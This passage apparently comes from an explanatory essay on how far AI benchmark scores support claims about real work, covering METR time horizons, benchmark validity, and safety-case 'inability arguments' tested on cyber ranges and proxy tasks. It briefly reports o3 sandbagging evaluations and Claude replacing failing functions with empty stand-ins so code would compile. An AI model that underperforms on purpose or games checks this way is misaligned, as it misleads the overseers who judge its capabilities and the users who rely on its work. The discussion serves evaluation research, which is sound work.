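Here θ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to a small increase in incoming work, and σ measures how easily more incoming work can replace effort at that stage. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were 0.5, a value invented for this example, 2.8 times as much incoming code would increase output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would increase it by only 26%. At such a stage, a model with a higher score on a coding benchmark would hardly increase output until a person or another model took over part of the reviewing.

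Software may go unused after it is released. On AXRP, Filan wished for more evidence of what people do with AI's output, such as how many downloads AI-written fiction gets. Demirer and colleagues collected similar evidence for four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Overall, more new apps have been released since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

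These figures may overstate the tools' effect because nobody assigned the tools at random, and developers may adopt one just as they begin a busy period. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits were 23% higher in the long run after developers adopted Docker, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the increase in commits. The effect on releases is less consistent, at 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for Codex and GitHub's own agent.

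The percentages also average each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase. The least active quarter of developers gained 217% from agents that work alongside them, and the most active quarter gained 62%. The data cover individual developers on public projects, so they are only indirect evidence of what a company gains.

A large increase in commits is compatible with the much smaller time savings METR found. METR fixed the tasks in advance, while developers on GitHub could make smaller commits, work longer hours or start projects they would otherwise have skipped. Finishing an unimportant job ten times as fast can also add very little value, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a later survey, although it warns that people find these quantities hard to estimate.

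### Does this count against the models' scores?

Someone who trusts the original scores can say that these studies measured interfaces, training and organisation, and that the models had the capability all along. This is a good defence of the claim that a model can do a task alone. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full case, and what participants did afterwards doesn't change that. The score would also be relevant to a system that sent a complete medical record straight to the model, or to an agent that does a whole job without supervision.

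If a day of training or a better interface would let people get most of the benefit of a model, the model's score is a reasonable guide to what they could soon achieve. Researchers can test whether it would by keeping the model the same and changing the training or the interface. Someone worried about misuse should consider the score either way, because a skilled attacker may get far more from a model than a novice does.

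But if somebody used the 94.9% to argue that chatbots would help the public make medical decisions, the same answer amounts to admitting that the score measured something else. A more realistic mix of test cases would not fix the argument, because the success rates in the weighted sum would still be for the model alone, while a person and a model do the target work together.

Some of what this answer attributes to the interface is also capability that the original test left out. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them. A model given the complete case never has to ask a question, so its score doesn't measure whether it would ask the right one. An evaluator could test this without a full trial by giving models the incomplete first messages that real people wrote and scoring whether the models ask about the missing symptom. The messages would have to come from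 real people because the simulated patients did not go wrong in the same cases as real people did.

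## What an unrealistic task can prove in one direction

Diagnosing an illness from a patient's complete case is easier than having to draw the symptoms out of the patient. If a model couldn't name the illness from the complete case, evaluators could conclude that it would also fail with real patients, without recruiting any. Success on the complete case proves much less, as the chatbot study showed. An unrealistic test that is easier than the real task can therefore provide good evidence that a model would fail at that task, but poor evidence that it would succeed. The reverse is true of a test that is harder than the real task.

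### Ceilings and floors

Suppose an evaluator describes each task by a list of features *x*, scaled so that a higher number always means a harder task. Let *s*(*x*) be the system's chance of success, and assume that it never rises when a feature gets harder. Then

$$x_{\text{test}} \le x_{\text{real}} \;\Rightarrow\; s(x_{\text{real}}) \le s(x_{\text{test}})$$

$$x_{\text{test}} \ge x_{\text{real}} \;\Rightarrow\; s(x_{\text{real}}) \ge s(x_{\text{test}})$$

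If a test is no harder than the real task in any respect, a system that fails the test would also fail the real task, so the test score is a ceiling on real-task performance. If the test is no easier in any respect, a system that passes it would also pass the real task, so the score is a floor. Either conclusion requires the comparison to hold for every feature at once.

This takes much less knowledge than the weighted sum. In the earlier worked example, the success rate on clear tasks was 80% in the test and 60% at work, where the missing facts had to come from a colleague. An evaluator who knew only that having to get a missing fact this way never helps could have concluded that the rate at work was at most 80%, without knowing how often facts go missing or how much harm this does. But that ceiling would also hold if the true rate were 6%.

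The evaluator has to know the direction of every difference that matters, including those that are easy to overlook. A bug in a small codebase is usually easier to fix than one in a large codebase. But if the hidden tests require a function name that the description never mentions, as in the pyreverse task, the task is harder than the job in that respect. When some differences make the task easier and others make it harder, the evaluator can't draw either inference without also knowing how large the differences are.

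Failing a task proves that a model can't do it only if the evaluator has fully elicited the model's abilities and run enough attempts. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time. A pass can also mislead, because a model that has memorized the answer or found a loophole in the scoring has taken an easier test than the evaluator intended.

### Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous

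AI developers rely on ceilings when they argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They can't let it attack a real power grid, so they give it a proxy task, an easier and safer substitute. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of this "inability argument". A red team, which thinks like an attacker, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause unacceptable harm. It then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could also do. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of them.

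The developer must also defend three assumptions: that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, that the model will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as users and the model are.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The paper starts with the "easiest" harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a computer system.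 Evaluators measure how non-experts and apprentices do on these challenges, and use the results to set the score at which the model would become a concern.

Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability. Correlation is not enough to set a ceiling on that ability, because performance on a challenge could correlate closely with real skill even if the challenge were harder than the crime. A challenge has one flag in one system, while a criminal can search thousands of organisations for one that is badly protected. A model that succeeded against 1% of those organisations would fail nearly every challenge but might still be very useful to the criminal. Starting with the easiest scenario guards against underestimating the model, but only if the red team has identified that scenario.

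They also list ways in which their argument could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might pick tasks that its model does badly on. A government's hackers might have private data that would let them fine-tune the model better than the evaluators could. To guard against such failures, they suggest setting the threshold low enough that a model somewhat better than its test results would still be safe. In 2024 they thought current models were very unlikely to be able to underperform on purpose, but o3's sandbagging has since made that harder to assume.

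### After the model passes the proxy

When a model passes an easier test, the test can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, but the pass doesn't show that it is. The developer then needs a harder proxy or a different argument, such as that safeguards would stop the model or that it wouldn't use the ability harmfully. Models' high scores on biology questions left the question of danger open in this way before the laboratory trial with novices.

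Anthropic reached this point with AI research. Most of its autonomy tests no longer distinguished between models, so when its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that staff could give for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the probability was nearly 50%. Anthropic also contacted the five people who at first gave a different answer to clarify, which METR thought could push answers towards lower risk.

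METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. Months of public use had also produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating much of any field that could be dangerous.

The same problem appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. Anthropic didn't run the automated research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It gave most weight to its staff's experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

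Anthropic also used a newer proxy called CoBench. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

This is a reasonable ceiling argument, because diagnosing problems is only part of a researcher's job. But the test may be harder than the job in one respect, since the model presumably can't question the people involved, as the original engineers could. The test also may not have elicited the model's full ability. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have cut its investigations short, but doubts that this affected the absolute score much.

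METR also tested Mythos 5.1. The model did markedly better than earlier ones on a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, which gives plentiful, clear feedback. But it was below expert level on an open-ended research task and on one involving conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Showing that a model lacks one necessary ability is enough to support this kind of conclusion. If replacing a researcher requires both engineering and judgement, a model with poor judgement can't do it, however good its engineering is.

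That reasoning doesn't work for the second part of the threshold. In its review of the February report, METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction. A test of judgement can't rule that out, so Anthropic tries to measure acceleration directly. It reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but it has withheld many of the indicators from the public and says that they lag behind events.

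Developers can also compare models instead of tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that this model doesn't extend what the company's most capable model can do. If that is right, any sound argument that the stronger model can't do something also applies to Opus 4.8, but the comparison can't make up for a weak argument about the stronger model.

### "The Last Ones"

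The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to test models mainly on capture-the-flag challenges. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute began building simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the older challenges were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps over all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18.

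AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a change from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI is explicit about how the range differs from a real attack. The table marks the direction in which each difference pushes the model's score, compared with an attack on a well-defended company:

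| Difference from the real attack | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Nobody is defending the network | Raises it |
| Common defensive software is missing | Raises it |
| Actions that would set off an alert carry no penalty | Raises it |
| The model starts with access to the network | Raises it |
| The network is small and vulnerable | Raises it |
| Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens | Lowers it |

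Five of the six differences make the range easier than attacking a well-defended company, so completing it doesn't show that a model could succeed at such an attack, and AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview would. The same result does support a claim about attacks on small, vulnerable companies with hardly any defences, when the attacker is already inside the network. For those attacks, the five differences largely disappear, and the token limit makes the range harder than the real thing. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking systems like these.

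The token limit makes failures on the range harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. A model that can't take over an undefended network should have little chance against a defended one, but this failure is evidence only about what Opus 4.6 can do with 100 million tokens. AISI found that models were still making progress as their budgets grew towards that limit, and an attacker might pay for more tokens.

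The effect of a limit is clearer on AISI's separate suite of narrower tasks, where a cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable over time. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

A failure on "Cooling Tower" can be misread in another way. The range is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts. Its failure therefore revealed almost nothing about its skill with industrial systems.

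Easy ranges are becoming less useful as models complete them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND report by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), argues that assessments now probably need people who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. Evaluators need more realism here because the models have passed the tests that were easier than the target work.

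### What one real success proves

A single success at a real job proves that the job can be done under those conditions. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the work took 11 days. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once, at a cost of about $165,000 at the public price. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

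Before Claude wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with it how to convert each pattern. He had it try three files before the other 1,445, and for most of the 11 days he read its output and changed its instructions when something went wrong. So the port proves that an expert who knows the program can get this result with this model and a good deal of preparation. Nobody translates half a million lines correctly by luck. Some outside evidence also indicates that people use the result. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

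The port doesn't show how often such projects succeed. If 50 people tried something equally ambitious and each had a 5% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 92%, and everyone would hear about the successes rather than the failures. Sumner didn't expect the port to work at first. Devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that on 9 May, with 99.8% of the tests passing, he wrote that there was a "very high chance" of throwing the code away. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so both had a reason to publicise a success.

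The job also suited the model unusually well. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. On one version of Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks, and Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any tests. The copies of Claude could therefore find most of their own mistakes. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

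The new version passed every test but still had bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards, all since fixed. In one case, Claude had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

The port is a good reason to expect success on a smaller translation with equally thorough tests and a similarly expert supervisor. It gives much less reason to expect success on a program with few tests, where both the model and the supervisor would miss more mistakes.

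### Systems that do hard things and fail easy ones

Ceilings and floors both depend on the assumption that making a task harder never makes success more likely. That assumption is false if "harder" means that people take longer. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. Models also failed every attempt at a METR code task that took maintainers less than five minutes.

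In a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. But Anthropic says that in everyday research the model often states easily checked guesses as facts, and sometimes keeps repeating an action that isn't working. Claude had similar lapses during the Bun port. About two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude began to interfere with each other's unsaved work. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins.

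Some of these lapses are habits that better instructions can correct, as Sumner's did. But because of such lapses, an evaluator can't infer from success at a 20-hour job that a model will manage a five-minute one, or from failure at the five-minute job that it can't do the longer one. The second inference is the worse mistake in a safety case, because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

The assumption is much more plausible when the two tasks are identical except for an obstacle that the evaluator has removed. Almost any series of actions that would take over a defended network would also work if the defenders were gone. Likewise, a complete medical case contains everything in the patient's incomplete message. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on performance should therefore start with the real task and remove obstacles, even if the resulting test is deliberately unrealistic. An invented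 task that seems easier may be harder for the model in some way that nobody noticed.

Removing an obstacle can make a task harder, because a hint meant to help can mislead the model, as the report's name may have misled o1 in METR's search task. Goemans and colleagues recommend revising the prompts and tools until no such spurious failures remain. Evaluators can also put the obstacles back one at a time. If a model's success rate falls with each defence that AISI adds to a range, those defences make the task harder for that model. If the rate rises when a defence is added, failure without that defence doesn't rule out success with it.

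## How evaluators argue from a suite to a claim about real work

AISI's results on "The Last Ones" were good evidence that Mythos Preview could attack a small, undefended company, but poor evidence that it could attack a well-defended one. It therefore makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what someone wants to conclude from it.

Cronbach and Meehl told psychologists in 1955 that researchers validate a principle for drawing inferences from a test, not the test itself. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later extended this idea to actions. He defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support both what people infer from a score and what they do because of it. A score may be good enough to rank models in a research paper but not to decide whether to release one.

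Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They have more reservations about using it to test logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model could reason well and still get the answer wrong through an arithmetic mistake. To avoid this, they suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and having the scoring program calculate the result. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, so they have probably seen some of the originals in training.

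### Kinds of evidence

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers all the important parts of an ability. One benchmark that Bean and colleagues reviewed defines "agentic capabilities" as a combination of abilities, including working out what the user intends and producing correctly structured output. If the benchmark tested only whether output was correctly structured, its content validity would be poor, even if it tested that carefully.

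Predictive validity is how well scores predict later performance. The medical exam questions in the chatbot study had low predictive validity, since a chatbot's exam score poorly predicted how well members of the public did with its help.

A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability. It has discriminant validity if its scores are less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks. A model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores tracked history trivia scores as closely as they tracked FrontierMath scores, they would be weak evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

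Kearns looked for these patterns in the results of 4,395 open models on 19 short language tasks. The correlation between scores was 0.93 for two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list, but only 0.11 for a task about sports and one about working out who is lying.

### What benchmark designers check

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review their 445 benchmarks, which came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how many of the benchmark papers did each of the following:

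| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. The designers also often chose tasks for convenience. In 12.3% of benchmarks, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 17.1% included any tasks drawn at random from a defined set.

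Fewer than a third of the papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting, which is the evidence that bears most directly on claims about real work. These counts are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, such as GDPval.

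### Estimating abilities from scores

Kearns goes beyond correlations and estimates the abilities behind the scores. The starting point is factor analysis, which psychologists use to study intelligence and personality:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here *x* is the list of a model's scores on the 19 tasks, and *f* is a shorter list of abilities, or "factors". *L* records how strongly each task depends on each ability, and *e* is error peculiar to one task, such as confusing wording. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the correlations between tasks. The researcher doesn't define the abilities in advance, so has to interpret them afterwards.

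With the raw scores, this method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. An earlier study had interpreted such a factor as a general ability. Kearns suspected that the factor mostly reflected model size, and built a version of the method in which each ability depends on a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values). This version also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. It produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first mattered most for tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third for tasks with several steps, on which mostly the largest models did well.

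Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size. But rescaling the scores without using any information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the results don't show how much of that factor reflected size and how much reflected ability.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new task. The method hid one task, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how scores on the hidden task depended on those abilities. It then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the difference came from a single task.

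Even with a better result, most of the inference to real work would still have lacked support. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice, and Kearns calls them contrived. Factor analysis can show that several tests measure something in common, but connecting that to a job requires data from the job.

### Kane's chain

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed writing out the argument from a score to its use as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence:

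1. Scoring leads from what the test-taker did to an observed score.
2. Generalisation leads from the observed score to the expected score, the average over all the similar tasks and attempts that the test might have included.
3. Extrapolation leads from the expected score to performance on the target work.
4. A decision rule leads from that performance to an action.

METR's scoring is fairly well supported. A program scores each attempt, and people completed every task at least once, so none is impossible. Where a task has a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold for success that represents human performance. They did so because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than human performance half the time. Counting partial scores instead raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two.

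To assess generalisation, METR recalculates the time horizon thousands of times, each time randomly resampling its tasks and attempts. A January 2026 METR note by one of the main researchers on the time-horizon paper gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

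Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that these intervals treat the human times as exact, although METR has only about three successful attempts per task. Kwa and colleagues separately added random errors to the times and found little effect on their forecast. Random errors tend to cancel across 170 tasks, but an error in the same direction on most tasks would not cancel, and resampling can't detect it.

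Whether to hand a task to a model depends on how reliable the user needs it to be. METR warns in its note that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task. Some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

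A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model is as good as a person who has two hours. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, but the contractors' horizon, measured the same way, was only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, because the contractors could earn more by giving up on a hard task and starting another.

Extrapolation has the weakest support because METR's tasks differ from real work in the ways METR lists. Kwa and colleagues ran several checks on whether their results would hold elsewhere.

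### The trend without the shortest tasks

Kwa and colleagues first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks that take people a minute or more. The trend was very uncertain because only two of the models dated from 2023. Among the 2024 models alone, the horizon doubled about every three months. To extend the trend back to GPT-2, they wrote 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. With these tasks included, the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

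To check whether the trend depends on these tiny tasks, Kwa and colleagues refitted it using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 to 2025. The doubling time was 172 days, which is within the interval.

Going from o3's 110 minutes to one working month (167 hours) would take about 6.5 doublings, which is 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling or 3.1 years at 172.

This is good evidence that the long trend isn't an artefact of the shortest tasks. But both fits use METR's own tasks, so they provide evidence about generalisation and little evidence about extrapolation.

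### SWE-bench Verified and its time estimates

The check on SWE-bench Verified uses tasks that METR did not write. Kwa and colleagues took published results for six models, from GPT-4 to o1, and calculated their time horizons by the same method. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite.

The human times probably explain much of this difference. Nobody had timed people on these tasks. Annotators had estimated how long an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code would need, and sorted the tasks into four ranges. Kwa and colleagues turned each range into a single number, such as 3.9 minutes for tasks of under 15 minutes. They then had contractors attempt six of the tasks:

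| Annotators' estimate | Time assumed | Contractors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (4 tasks) | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours (2 tasks) | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

SWE-bench Verified's time estimates were about right for the long tasks but more than eight times too short for the easiest ones. Weak models solve mostly easy tasks, so this error makes their horizons look much too short, but it affects strong models less. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's suite. For o1, the figures were 51 and 39 minutes. Between those two models, the horizon therefore doubled six times on SWE-bench Verified and fewer than three times on METR's suite.

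The error is hard to correct. The easiest tasks average 33 minutes, longer than the 30 minutes assumed for the next range up. The corrected tasks might therefore hardly differ in length, and a time horizon depends on such differences. The check provides no evidence that progress is slower on real repairs, but it can't show how fast progress is. It also shows that errors in human times can change a measured growth rate by a large factor.

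### METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the five issues from METR's own code, splitting one issue in two. The tasks were real and recent, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, attempted four of the tasks.

This raises the question of whose time predicts a model's success. The table compares o1's average grade from the maintainers with the chance of success that METR's formula gives, using o1's 39-minute horizon and the usual β of 0.6:

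| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Prediction from maintainer's time | Prediction from contractor's time | o1's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 86% | 35% | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 64% | 29% | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 86% | 38% | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 86% | 32% | 0 |
| Average | | | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

The grades include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates. On average, the grades are closer to the prediction from the contractors' times, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that horizons correspond better to the labour of someone who doesn't know the project. But neither set of times predicts which tasks o1 could do. It did well on two of the three tasks that took maintainers five minutes, but never managed the third, which was to add comments to ten files.

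Models and contractors also struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools, and one wondered what bootstrapping was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase. The match between the models' success rates and the contractors' times may therefore be partly a coincidence, and four tasks are too few to tell.

A blog post, *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that METR should have drawn a stronger conclusion, because most programmers know their projects well and a model that might replace them has to compete with that knowledge. METR chose tasks that need little background, which makes the comparison with contractors fairer but makes the test less like most programming jobs. The objection is strong if the target work is a maintainer's job, but a contractor is the right comparison for a company choosing between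 a model and a freelancer who has never seen its code.

The choice changes the numbers a lot. If the 5- to 18-fold ratio held for longer tasks, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would equal only 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time.

### Which result should be the headline?

Witkin thinks METR emphasized the wrong result. Kwa and colleagues report results separately for the messier half of their suite, and according to Witkin, no model succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks. He argues that if this half is the better guide to real work, METR should have made its results the main finding. The criticism is serious because it relies on METR's own account of what makes a task realistic.

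But the 30% is hard to interpret by itself. Part of the low success rate is due to length, since messier tasks tend to be longer. Success on messier tasks of under an hour had risen 40 points by May 2025, so it must have been at least 40% by then. The 30% therefore can't be the success rate on those shorter tasks at that date, though it could be the rate for the messier half as a whole or for an earlier group of models.

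A separate time horizon for the messier half would be a better headline figure because it would take task length into account. Each additional point of messiness goes with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If the messier half averaged two points more messiness than the whole suite, a 50% chance of success would fall to about 34%, which corresponds to a horizon roughly half as long under METR's formula.

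### Level and rate of growth

METR's reply to criticisms of this kind is that its forecasts depend much more on how fast the horizon grows than on its current level. If *D* is the doubling time, *h* the current horizon and *M* the horizon of interest, the time until models reach *M* is

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{M}{h}$$

Kwa and colleagues start from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, models would need one more doubling, which would delay the date by only 0.6 years. Even if it were a tenth as long, the delay would be only about two years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

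This is a good reply when the error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor and the question is about a distant date. It doesn't help an employer who wants to know whether a model can do a two-hour job today, because a tenfold error in the model's horizon could determine whether it is useful to them.

The reply fails if the error depends on task length. Witkin argues that METR's contractors often lacked specialist expertise, and that specialists might be much faster on long tasks but hardly any faster on short ones. Suppose the human times are right for two-second tasks, and the error grows steadily with the logarithm of task length until a 110-minute task would take a specialist only 22 minutes. The time horizon would then have doubled 9.4 times between GPT-2 and o3 instead of 11.7, and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 258. Models would reach a horizon of one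 working month 6.2 years after o3 instead of 3.7.

According to METR's note, such errors should have little effect on the doubling time, because task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000. In this example, the doubling time rises by only a quarter, but that increase and the lower starting level together delay the forecast date by two and a half years.

The few available measurements suggest the opposite. On METR's own code, contractors took 14 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the five-minute tasks, but only 5.5 times as long on the 20-minute task. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates for people who knew the code also differed from the contractors' times much more on short tasks than on long ones. If that pattern held generally, the horizon would be growing faster when measured in insiders' time than METR reports. But ten tasks are too few to settle this, and knowing a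 project is different from having the specialist expertise that Witkin means.

Kwa and colleagues describe another error that would make growth look too slow. They ignore failed human attempts when they calculate how long a task takes. On long tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed, so the true lengths may be greater than METR's ratings. According to METR's note, most of the longer tasks have no human timing, only an estimate. A consistent mistake in those estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

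The more serious danger for the forecast is that performance improves at different rates on the suite and on real work. METR's note points out that developers can train models on any automatically gradable task, so success on such tasks may grow faster than success on other work. If the two horizons started equal but the one for real work doubled half as often, they would differ by a factor of 16 after eight doublings on the suite and four on real work.

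A single measurement of the level could not show this, so evaluators would have to test several generations of models on the same kind of real work. The limited evidence is mixed. Models improved about equally fast on METR's messier and cleaner tasks, but METR's study of maintainers found weak signs of slower growth under the maintainers' standards.

Even if the growth rate were correct, it would be unclear what a one-month horizon means. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but every task in METR's suite is self-contained. In its note, METR asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. It concludes that there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves a system working with a person over several exchanges.

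### Making the argument for one company

To argue soundly from a suite to real work, evaluators have to name the target work and list how the suite differs from it, including the direction of each difference. They also have to state a range for the result and run a test on tasks that differ systematically from those in the suite.

Suppose a company is considering an agent for jobs that take its engineers two hours. The agent has a 12-hour horizon, about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's formula gives an 83% chance of success, but "two-hour jobs" is too vague a target. A more precise target is "requests about our billing system that our own engineers finish in two hours, where the reviewer would accept the agent's first attempt".

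The company then adjusts for two differences. First, its engineers know the billing system, whereas METR's contractors did not know METR's code, so a two-hour job might take an outsider anywhere from two to 36 hours. This can only lower the estimate, and at 36 hours the formula gives 28%. Second, a reviewer is stricter than an automatic test. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 57% of the automatic score, which would reduce the 28% to 16%. If neither difference mattered, the estimate would stay at 83%.

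A range of 16% to 83% is too wide to act on, but the company could narrow it by paying a few outsiders to do some of the jobs and timing them. If they took three times as long as the company's own engineers, the range would be 37% to 65%.

The company should write this range down before it tests the agent. The test should include the kinds of request that METR's suite lacks, such as those that depend on an undocumented decision or an answer from another department. Requests that already come with good automatic tests would be easier to score, but they would mostly check the part of the argument that least needs checking. With 30 requests, the margin of error would be at most about 18 percentage points. If the agent succeeded on only three of them, the company would know that it had left an important difference off its list or underestimated one, and it would need to find out which before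 using the same reasoning for other work.
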